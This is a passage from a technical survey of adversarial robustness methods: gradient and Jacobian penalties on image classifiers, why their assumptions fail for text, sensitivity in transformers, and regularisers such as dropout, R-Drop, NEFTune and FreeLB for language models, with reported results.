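Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of defensive dropout to the large variance of the gradients between dropout masks, which an attacker can reduce by averaging gradients over several masks. They computed the attack's gradients on randomly sampled subnetworks and ran 100 steps for each attack setting. Their comparison with activation pruning also suggests that the attack was too weak, since Athalye and colleagues had already reduced that defence to 0% accuracy, although on a different network. Athalye and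 colleagues did not test defensive dropout, which was published months after their study.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, applied dropout to the input pixels in both training and testing. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a new random dropout rate for each image. With 90% of the pixel values missing, it classified 83.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images. Higher dropout rates made the network more robust to PGD attacks but less accurate on clean images.

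The attack by Hosseini and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten masks, but counted only the pixel values that each mask kept. At a dropout rate of 90%, all ten masks drop about 35% of the pixel values (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), which therefore receive no gradient in that step. More masks might have made the attack stronger. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Gradient penalties on small images

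A gradient penalty doesn't make the network random, so it avoids the masking that randomness can cause. In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed penalising the input gradient as a defence against adversarial examples. Jakubovitz and Giryes compared this penalty with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, their own Jacobian penalty and adversarial training.

One of the attacks, DeepFool, uses the first-order estimate of the margin from the section on Jacobian penalties to find the nearest boundary, moves there, and repeats until the prediction changes. Scaling all the logits by the same factor does not affect it. The table gives the length of the perturbation DeepFool needed as a percentage of the length of the image vector, averaged over images.

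| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
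| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the length of the perturbation needed to fool the network, without reducing clean accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, it made the perturbation five times as long as for an undefended network. The input-gradient penalty helped much less. Of the defences used alone, the Jacobian penalty also worked best against FGSM.

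The third attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), repeatedly changes whichever pixel has the most influence on the prediction. Against it, the Jacobian penalty worked best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest this is because the Frobenius norm relates to the Euclidean length of a perturbation, whereas JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

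The results support the first-order argument for penalising the Jacobian, but they don't show that the penalty can replace adversarial training. DeepFool may not find the shortest perturbation, so the true minimum distances could be smaller. The adversarial training in the comparison also hardly changed the result on CIFAR-10, so it was probably much weaker than the PGD training that kept 47% accuracy in the tests by Athalye and colleagues.

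*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) acknowledges that earlier input-gradient penalties were not competitive with multi-step adversarial training, but reports that its own was. It estimates the penalty from finite differences instead of double backpropagation. The method compares the loss at an image with the loss a small distance h away in the direction of the gradient. The difference divided by h is approximately the length of the gradient. Holding the direction fixed lets the optimiser reduce this quantity without computing explicit second derivatives. With this method, training a robust ImageNet classifier took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

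### When the linear approximation fails

All these penalties act at the training image, so the loss can still rise sharply further away if it curves upwards.

The two-by-two model shows how large the error can be. At (3, 3), with the first class correct, the L1 norm of the input gradient is 0.0148. If an attacker can change each input by up to 1, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by at most 0.0148. But the worst perturbation leads to (2, 4), where the logits are tied and the L1 norm of the gradient is 3. The loss rises by 0.691, about 47 times the predicted maximum.

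In 2018, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed penalising this change in the gradient. Their penalty is the squared length of

g(x + hz) − g(x)

where g is the input gradient, z is a direction that raises the loss, and h is the length of the step. For small h, it measures the curvature of the loss along z. In the example, a step from (3, 3) to (2, 4) gives a penalty of 4.95, while the squared length of the gradient at (3, 3) is only 0.00012.

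The method that Chongli Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019 searches for the perturbation within the limit at which the linear approximation is most wrong. Call the largest error γ:

γ = largest value of |loss(x + e) − loss(x) − g·e|

For any perturbation e within the limit, it follows that

loss(x + e) ≤ loss(x) + |g·e| + γ

In the example, γ is 0.676. Qin and colleagues penalise γ and also |g·e| at the perturbation the search finds. If both terms are small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss by much. A small γ also works against gradient masking, because the gradient at the clean image is then a good guide to the loss nearby. The inequality is exact, but the search may not find the largest error, so in practice the method gives no guarantee. The search also takes additional gradient steps, as adversarial training does.

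Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their Jacobian penalty already limits the curvature of the boundaries between classes. Their argument approximates the second derivatives of each logit by products of its first derivatives. This approximation can't hold in general, since a linear model has nonzero first derivatives but its second derivatives are all zero.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a simple penalty on the input gradient can come close to adversarial training on ImageNet, provided that the network uses smooth activation functions. They trained a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. It had smooth activations instead of ReLUs. They started from an ordinary pretrained network and minimised

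0.8 × (loss) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × (L1 norm of the input gradient)

Here ε is the attack limit, 4/255, and σ is 0.225, the factor used to rescale the pixel values. The first-order formula for the worst-case loss would weight the loss and the penalty equally, so the penalty here has 1.5 times the relative weight it has in that formula.

The table compares the result with three-step PGD adversarial training, which followed the best published method at the time. The middle columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

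| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Against attacks limited to 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. Both methods reduced clean accuracy by more than six percentage points. Strengthening the penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points. The gap between the methods was smaller for weaker attacks, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training with a lower attack limit might have done better against them.

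The penalty protected the networks well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each photograph, even though they never saw a perturbed image while training with it. In a further test with a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy with the penalty stayed within ten percentage points of accuracy with adversarial training at every perturbation limit up to 32/255. A limit of 4/255 is already about three times the largest change for which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found the two methods nearly equivalent.

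To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with a smooth function, either GELU or SiLU. They briefly fine-tuned the networks to restore accuracy, then trained them with the gradient penalty or with adversarial training. Robust accuracy in the table is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
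|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty failed with ReLUs, but with either smooth function it nearly matched adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. In the one-unit network f(x) = a·max(0, bx + c), the derivative with respect to x is ab when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Changing c can therefore remove the sensitivity by switching the unit off, but the derivative of the penalty with respect to c is zero on both sides of the switch, so the penalty does not lead the optimiser to change c. With a smooth activation, the derivative changes gradually, so the optimiser can take the effect of c into account.

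The penalty still has useful derivatives with respect to a and b, which may be why it worked in the smaller ReLU networks of earlier studies. Even in smooth networks, accuracy collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or if the optimiser, unlike Adam, did not adapt its step sizes to the gradients.

Robustness may depend on where in the image the input gradients are largest, as well as on a small gradient norm. In the ordinary Swin Transformer, they were largest in flat areas, whereas in both robust networks they were largest along edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained another network to align the gradients of its logits with the edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. It reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

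## Which assumptions made for images fail for text

Penalties on the derivatives at clean images can make image classifiers considerably more robust to attack. The case for expecting a similar benefit on text rests on four premises:

1. Inputs that are close in the chosen distance mean the same, so the model should treat them alike.
2. The perturbations that matter in practice are close in that distance.
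3. The first-order expansion predicts how the output changes over that distance.
4. Making the model less sensitive costs little accuracy on the task.

For small adversarial perturbations of images, all four hold well enough to be useful. None of them holds reliably for text.

### Distance and meaning

Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 almost never changes what a person sees in a photograph, but larger changes are more likely to. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered digits to resemble a different class while changing each pixel by at most 0.4 of its range. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. On the altered digits, it agreed with human labellers 60% of the time if an algorithm had made the changes, and 12% of the time if a person had.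 The certificate was correct about the network's stability, but people no longer saw the original digit.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if, for any input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because one could use it to classify any input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Pixel distance is not aligned, but an image's label almost never changes within some useful radius.

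Text may have no radius within which every change preserves the meaning. Inserting "not" into "The film was good" is a single word edit, but it reverses the meaning. Changing the sentence to "I enjoyed watching this movie" takes five word edits and leaves none of the original words, but roughly preserves the meaning.

Distance between embeddings can be a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Suppose each word is one token and any two different tokens have embeddings a distance of 1 apart. Replacing every word of a four-word sentence then moves the input by √4 = 2. A model whose answer stays the same within that distance would give the same answer to every four-word text. In real models, words with similar meanings often have similar embeddings, but so do opposites such as "good" and "bad", because they occur in similar contexts.

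*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) tests language models on questionnaires and scores paraphrases and negations separately, because a consistent model gives the same answer to a paraphrased question and the opposite answer to a negated one.

### Real edits and the space between tokens

An attacker can change an image almost continuously, because each step in a pixel's value is only 1/255 of the range. An attacker who can only submit text has to choose tokens from the vocabulary, and nearly all the points around a token's embedding don't correspond to any token.

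Derivative penalties for text act on the embeddings, as in the work of Jukić and Šnajder, or on a later layer. In *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden layer, because the discreteness of words would have complicated the mathematics. Either way, replacing a token moves its embedding by a finite distance set by the embedding table.

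Li and colleagues list several ways text can vary while conveying the same information, including word choice, sentence structure, typing errors and style. A typing error can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, and a change of sentence structure can move most of the words to new positions. Natural variation is also a problem for images, where the Jacobian penalty helped little with hand gestures by unfamiliar people. Tiny changes to an image are a threat too because an attacker can make them, but only someone who can bypass the text input can make the corresponding changes to an embedding.

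### When the derivative at a token is misleading

On images, a penalty at the clean input can be combined with smoother activations or a curvature penalty, so that the linear approximation holds across the small changes an attacker can make. In text, replacing one token with another may change the input far too much for the approximation to hold.

For example, let a sentiment classifier's score be

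s(e) = 4 tanh(5e)

where e is the embedding of one word, here a single number, and the rest of the sentence is fixed. A positive score means a favourable review. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. Let "film" have the embedding 1 and "movie" the embedding −1.

At "film", the score is 4.00 and its derivative is only 0.0036. Replacing "film" with "movie" is a step of −2, so the linear approximation estimates that the score will fall by 0.007. It falls by 8, to −4.00, and the predicted class flips. Including the second derivative, which is −0.036, raises the estimated fall only to 0.08, so a curvature penalty at "film" would not reveal the problem either.

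The straight line s(e) = 4e gives almost the same scores for both words, but its squared derivative is 16, compared with 0.000013 for the S-shaped function. Training could therefore cut a Jacobian penalty by a factor of more than a million by moving the steep part of the function into the gap between the two words, without changing the model's response to actual text.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to an input change of any size. With a constant of 1, if the embeddings of "film" and "movie" are 2 apart, replacing one word with the other could change the score by at most 2. But the same limit would apply to "good" and "bad" if they were equally far apart, even though that replacement should flip the prediction.

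### Tasks that need high sensitivity

How much harm a limit on sensitivity does depends on how often changing the input changes the correct answer. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured this for 15 language tasks. They started from a definition for strings of zeros and ones, in which a function's sensitivity at a string is the number of positions where changing the entry changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The most sensitive function is parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any entry changes the answer, so its sensitivity equals the length of the string.

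In language, many single-word changes produce implausible text, and sometimes the meaning changes only if a whole phrase does. Hahn and colleagues therefore used block sensitivity:

1. Divide the text into non-overlapping blocks, each containing one or more words.
2. For each block, generate plausible replacements and keep the rest of the text fixed.
3. Compute the variance of the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, across the replacements.
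4. Add up the variances, and take the largest total over all possible divisions.

A block contributes 1 if half its replacements give −1 and half give 1, and 0 if the answer never changes. The language model XLNet generated ten replacements per block, and another language model, RoBERTa, supplied the answers. There are too many possible blocks to try, so the estimates are lower bounds.

The review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" had a block sensitivity of 0.93. For "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" it was 1.88, because changes in any of three places could make the review negative. Sensitivity was higher in tasks that need reasoning, with the highest averages in the paraphrase task MRPC, the pronoun-resolution task WSC and RTE, which tests whether one text implies another. One RTE example asked whether a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple implied that he had worked there, and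 changes in any of five places could remove the implication.

RoBERTa's own brittleness could have inflated these figures, so Hahn and colleagues repeated the calculation with human labels for RTE and for film reviews. The human labels gave somewhat lower estimates for RTE, but RTE was still clearly more sensitive than the film review task.

In a highly sensitive task, the correct answer changes for many plausible variations of the input. This differs from vulnerability to adversarial examples, where only the model's answer changes. A penalty on every derivative discourages the model's answer from changing in either case.

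For some simple classifiers, Hahn and colleagues prove that low sensitivity limits which tasks the model can represent. Suppose a model averages feature vectors of length at most C, each computed from k neighbouring words, and then applies a function with Lipschitz constant L. Its block sensitivity is at most

2L²C²k²

however long the text is. If C and k are both 1, reproducing a block sensitivity of 5 requires L to be at least √2.5, or about 1.58. Any lower limit on L makes the correct behaviour impossible.

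Large pretrained models are much less limited by a task's sensitivity. Across tasks, the correlation between block sensitivity and improvement over always guessing the most common class was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word embeddings and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that a model learns useful high-sensitivity operations during pretraining, and that fine-tuning adds a low-sensitivity classifier to them. If so, limiting the sensitivity of the final classifier may do little harm to performance, while a penalty on derivatives with respect to the embeddings would also penalise the pretrained operations.

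Other evidence suggests that language modelling involves complicated interactions between words. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers first learn interactions among a few tokens. The models keep learning interactions among many tokens after their error on the simpler interactions has levelled off.

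### The bias of transformers towards low sensitivity

Transformers tend to learn low-sensitivity functions even without a penalty. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a RoBERTa model and an LSTM from scratch on two paraphrase tasks. They added Gaussian noise to one token's embedding at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. On MRPC, it changed for 0.2% of token positions with RoBERTa and 15% with the LSTM. On QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, the figures were 3% and 9%.

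They chose noise over random token replacements because a replacement may lie far from the original embedding. Their results therefore don't measure stability under real edits. The noise was also far from small: its variance was 15, on embeddings that they had first normalised. If normalisation gives the entries a variance of about 1, the noise was nearly four times as large as the embedding itself. A model that almost never changes its prediction under such noise may be using redundant information, or it may be ignoring words that matter. On MRPC, where small changes often alter the correct answer, the second possibility is a real concern. (The measurements used training examples, so memorisation may also have contributed.)

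Vasudeva and colleagues consider low sensitivity an advantage and have direct evidence for this on images. They trained a vision transformer with a penalty on how much its output changed when noise was added to one patch of an image. This improved its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, particularly those with noise or blur. They did not run a corresponding test on text.

A bias towards low sensitivity can be a disadvantage when a task needs high sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights have large effects.

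Noise in the training data can make this worse, according to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026). Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if three particular words are all present, and each occurs independently in half of the texts. Noise adds or removes each word with probability 0.25, but the label stays the same. Even when all three words appear in the noisy text, the chance that all three were in the original is only 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction from noisy text is therefore always "no", a rule with zero sensitivity. A learner biased towards low sensitivity will tend to settle on such a rule, even when it could in principle have recovered the correct one. Random word changes used as a regulariser could have a similar effect if they alter words the label depends on.

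These limits do not always hold in practice. The theory in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn FIRST, the function that returns the first symbol of a string, but they learned it in experiments on strings of practical length.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that a preference for simple functions works very well on average, but finds real tasks for which the usual architectures are not the best choice. It also points out that researchers arrived at today's activation functions by trial and error, largely on vision tasks.

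### Excessive invariance

A network can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls the second problem excessive invariance and demonstrates it with an invertible image classifier. The network's final vector has as many entries as the image, and some of them serve as the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the remaining entries of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the logits of the first. They found much the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for an image with nearly matching logits.

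One proposed reason that networks ignore relevant features is that cross-entropy rewards predicting the correct label but does not require the network to use every relevant feature. A network can do well on test images by using only a few highly predictive features. A Jacobian penalty does not correct this, because the derivative with respect to an ignored feature is already zero.

Language models have similar failures. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) found that question-answering systems relied on a few words and often gave important nouns and adjectives hardly any weight. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension benchmark, tests models on paraphrased questions and on questions designed to expose over-stability, the failure to respond to differences that matter. The models' performance fell less on the paraphrased questions.

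Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether reducing one problem makes the other worse. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the prediction changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The table gives each attack's success rate, so lower is better.

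| Training | BERT: synonym | BERT: antonym | RoBERTa: synonym | RoBERTa: antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made both models tested more vulnerable to antonym attacks. This may be partly because the "synonyms" were words with similar embeddings, which don't always have the same meaning. In one example, the attack replaced "continued" with "incessant".

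The trade-off can be avoided. A2T, a form of adversarial training, reduced the success of synonym attacks by about a third or more and barely changed the success of antonym attacks. The antonym figures probably overstate the failures, because some antonym substitutions leave the correct label unchanged.

### Penalising chosen directions or pairs

A sensitivity penalty need not apply equally in all directions. If u is the difference between the embeddings of a word and its synonym, one can penalise the squared length of Ju, where J is the network's Jacobian with respect to the word's embedding. Sensitivity in other directions, such as from "good" to "bad", is then not penalised unless those directions have a component along u.

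This removes the need for every nearby input to have the same meaning, but it still relies on the linear approximation. For "film" and "movie", the approximation predicts a change of 0.007, or 0.00005 when squared, while comparing the two outputs directly gives a squared difference of 64. A consistency penalty on such pairs can cover edits of any length, including a paraphrase that changes every word, as long as someone supplies pairs that have the same meaning.

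But a model can satisfy a penalty on matching pairs by giving the same answer to everything. The task loss discourages this, though perhaps not enough to protect rare distinctions. The balanced method in the table adds pairs that should differ. In its pairwise version, Chen and colleagues add the following to the usual loss:

α d(x, xₛ) + β max(0, m − d(x, xₐ))

xₛ is the text with synonyms substituted, xₐ is the text with an antonym substituted, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls synonym pairs together, and the second pushes antonym pairs apart until the distance between them is at least m. With α, β and m all equal to 1, a synonym pair at a distance of 0.1 and an antonym pair at 0.3 add 0.1 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.8 to the loss.

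This reduced the success of both attacks, with almost no change in accuracy on the original examples. It protected against synonym attacks less well than A2T or SAFER, but it was the only method in the table that substantially reduced antonym failures. Training and testing both used one-word antonym substitutions, so the results don't show whether the model also became more responsive to other changes of meaning, such as an inserted "not".

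## Dropout and embedding noise in language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset, such as labelled sentences or instructions with sample answers. Dropout used to be standard in both stages, but it has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large models. Fine-tuning still makes repeated passes over small datasets, and several fine-tuning methods extend dropout or perturb the embeddings. Their developers mostly reported gains on clean text, which are evidence of better generalisation but not of lower input sensitivity.

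### Where dropout acts in a transformer

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Dropout typically acts on the embeddings before the first layer, on the attention weights, and on the output of each block before the residual connection.

Suppose a token attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dropout rate is 0.1. If dropout removes the 0.5 weight, the other two are scaled up to 0.333 and 0.222, and the token that had the largest weight contributes nothing. Dropout on a block's output is milder because the residual connection still carries the block's input forward unchanged.

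Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the hidden units. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that BERT, GPT-2 and T5, influential transformers from 2018 and 2019, used a dropout rate of only 0.1.

These models were small by today's standards, and so were many of the training corpora. BERT was trained for 40 passes over its corpus, according to *No Train No Gain* (2023). After the first pass, a model has trained on every sentence, so it can reduce the training loss by memorising details that don't help with new text. Dropout makes memorising harder. In 2020, Wei and colleagues still described dropout as the norm for both small and large language models, and the large improvements in perplexity they measured were on corpora of at most 103 million tokens.

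### Pretraining in a single pass

So much text is now available that even the largest models typically train for at most one epoch, or pass through the data, as *No Train No Gain* notes. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each example before training on it. If the corpus contains few duplicates, the training loss therefore already estimates the loss on new text, and dropout has hardly any generalisation gap to close. Its penalty still favours weights that predict less well when all the units are active.

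*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested a similar schedule, with no dropout in the first epoch and a higher rate in each later one. In 2023, the developers of LLaMA, Meta's open model, did not report using dropout, though they did not state a rate of zero either. Liu and colleagues describe a general trend towards removing dropout from large-scale pretraining.

They tested whether this was the right choice by pretraining models for one epoch with and without dropout. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a large mixed corpus called the Pile. (The main text describes the BERT model as BERT-base, but the appendix names BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters.)

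The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models trained this way also did better on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena and tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. After fine-tuning, the BERT model trained without dropout answered questions better on SQuAD and was marginally more accurate on MNLI. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which other researchers had recommended for reducing underfitting, was also worse than using none.

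This is good evidence against dropout in single-epoch pretraining at these sizes. But the training runs were small (eight days on two to four GPUs), and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting increases with the number of parameters. The result also doesn't apply to developers who run out of new text and train on the same text more than once.

None of these tests perturbed the input, so they don't show whether removing dropout made the models more sensitive. A further experiment comes closer to testing this. Liu and colleagues describe two opposite expectations. Dropout might make a model's factual knowledge more stable under rewording, because the model can't rely on particular combinations of features, or it might lead the model to store several separate copies of a fact, so that different wordings of a question get different answers.

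They changed facts stored in the BERT models and tested the new facts with wordings they had not used for the edits. With MEND, an editing method that converts a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted weight change, edits succeeded more often in the model pretrained without dropout. With another method, ReFT, the difference was not significant. The MEND result fits the idea of separate copies, but it measures how well an edit carries over to other wordings, not how consistently an unedited model answers them.

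### R-Drop: making two dropout masks agree

Liu and colleagues kept dropout on during fine-tuning, where they passed over the data two or three times. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, had strengthened dropout for such settings by penalising disagreement between two masks. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the same example through the network twice, with a different random mask each time.
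2. Compute the predicted probabilities from each run, P and Q.
3. Add the cross-entropy losses of the two runs.
4. Add a penalty on the difference between P and Q, and update the weights.

If y is the correct class, the objective for one example is

−log P(y) − log Q(y) + (α/2) [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(P‖Q) is the sum over classes of P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)) and is zero only if P and Q are equal. Suppose the first of two classes is correct, P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy losses add up to 0.616, KL(P‖Q) is 0.226 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.311. With α = 1, the penalty adds the average of the two divergences, 0.269.

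The expansion used earlier for dropout shows what this penalises. For small changes, the average of the two divergences is half of ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the difference between the two logit vectors and H is the loss Hessian. Because the masks are independent, the difference has twice the variance that one mask produces. If R is the explicit dropout penalty derived by Wei and colleagues, the average divergence is therefore about 2R. Each cross-entropy term already contains R once, so the whole objective is approximately

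2 [loss + (1 + α)R]

With α = 5, R-Drop is thus roughly equivalent to making the dropout penalty six times as strong without dropping more units. It still penalises sensitivity to changes in the activations rather than in the text, since both runs receive the same text.

Liang and colleagues used α = 5 for translation, where the usual quality measure is BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. On a small German–English dataset, R-Drop raised BLEU from 34.64 to 37.25. The score was 36.05 with α = 1 and 36.95 with α = 10. On WikiText-103, R-Drop lowered the test perplexity of a basic transformer from 26.62 to 24.94. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks including MNLI, MRPC and RTE, it raised BERT-base's average score on eight tasks from 82.85 to 84.06.

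All these gains are on clean data. R-Drop also requires more computation per step, much like doubling the batch size, and takes longer to converge.

### NEFTune: random noise on the embeddings

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, perturbed the embeddings instead of the hidden units, while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. For each training example, the method converts the text into a table X of embeddings, with L tokens and d entries per token. It then draws a table U of the same size, with entries uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and trains on the noisy embeddings. The objective is the average over U of

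loss(X + (α/√(Ld)) U)

The noise added to the whole text has a Euclidean norm of about α/√3, regardless of the text's length. For 100 tokens with 4,096 entries each and α = 5, no entry changes by more than 0.008. The total noise has a norm of about 2.9, and the noise on each token has a norm of about 0.29. In a text four times as long, the noise per token is half as large.

Bishop's analysis of input noise implies that this adds a small penalty on average sensitivity to the embeddings. But Jain and colleagues did not measure sensitivity. Their main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 won after fine-tuning on four instruction datasets, and the average length of its answers in characters.

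| Fine-tuning dataset | Wins, ordinary | Wins, NEFTune | Length, ordinary | Length, NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

NEFTune's longer answers could confound the comparison, because both human and automated judges tend to prefer length. Jain and colleagues checked this with an older LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, which won 32.4% of comparisons. Asking it for long, comprehensive answers raised this to 48.0%. Forcing it to write at least 250 tokens made its answers slightly longer than NEFTune's but raised its win rate to only 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for NEFTune. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although forcing a model to write more may just produce padding.

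The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With ChatGPT as judge instead of GPT-4, NEFTune raised LLaMA-2's win rate on Alpaca from 48.3% to 62.6%, less than half the improvement in the table. Some of the researchers compared 140 pairs of answers and preferred NEFTune in 75% of the pairs that were not ties. GPT-4 chose NEFTune 93% of the time when it compared the same two models directly.

Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights. With ChatGPT as the judge, the best of three noise levels raised the Alpaca win rate from 26.7% to 31.4%.

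Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from overfitting to the exact wording and format of the instruction data. In support, the model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Training with noise might also make the model less sensitive to how a user phrases a request, but testing that would require rephrased requests. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) treat stability under paraphrases and typing errors as separate from accuracy. A preference score on unmodified instructions doesn't measure this stability.

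The noise may also be unlike a change of wording. Jain and colleagues took 5,200 training examples, added noise at the levels they had used, and looked up the nearest token in the vocabulary for each noisy embedding. It was always the original token, so the noise never amounted to a different word.

### Embedding perturbations that raise the loss

A random perturbation rarely points in the direction to which a model is most sensitive. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used the gradient to find that direction. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings X, their perturbation has length ε and points along g:

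r = ε g / (length of g)

One method minimises loss(X) + loss(X + r). *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) explains that the perturbation r comes from a linear approximation of the loss around the embeddings. The method is therefore close to an input-gradient penalty. It requires normalised embeddings, because otherwise the model could make a fixed perturbation size ε negligible by learning larger embeddings.

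A variant called virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities the most. It needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow noted that adversarial training can be regarded as either a regulariser or a defence against an attacker. The improvements they reported were in sentiment and topic classification.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied the idea to the fine-tuning of pretrained transformers. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but earlier work had found that it could raise accuracy on text, and this was the effect they wanted. FreeLB repeats the following steps K times for each batch:

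1. Compute the loss at X + δ, where δ starts as small random noise.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients with respect to both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Add the weight gradient, divided by K, to a running total.
4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. If it is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.

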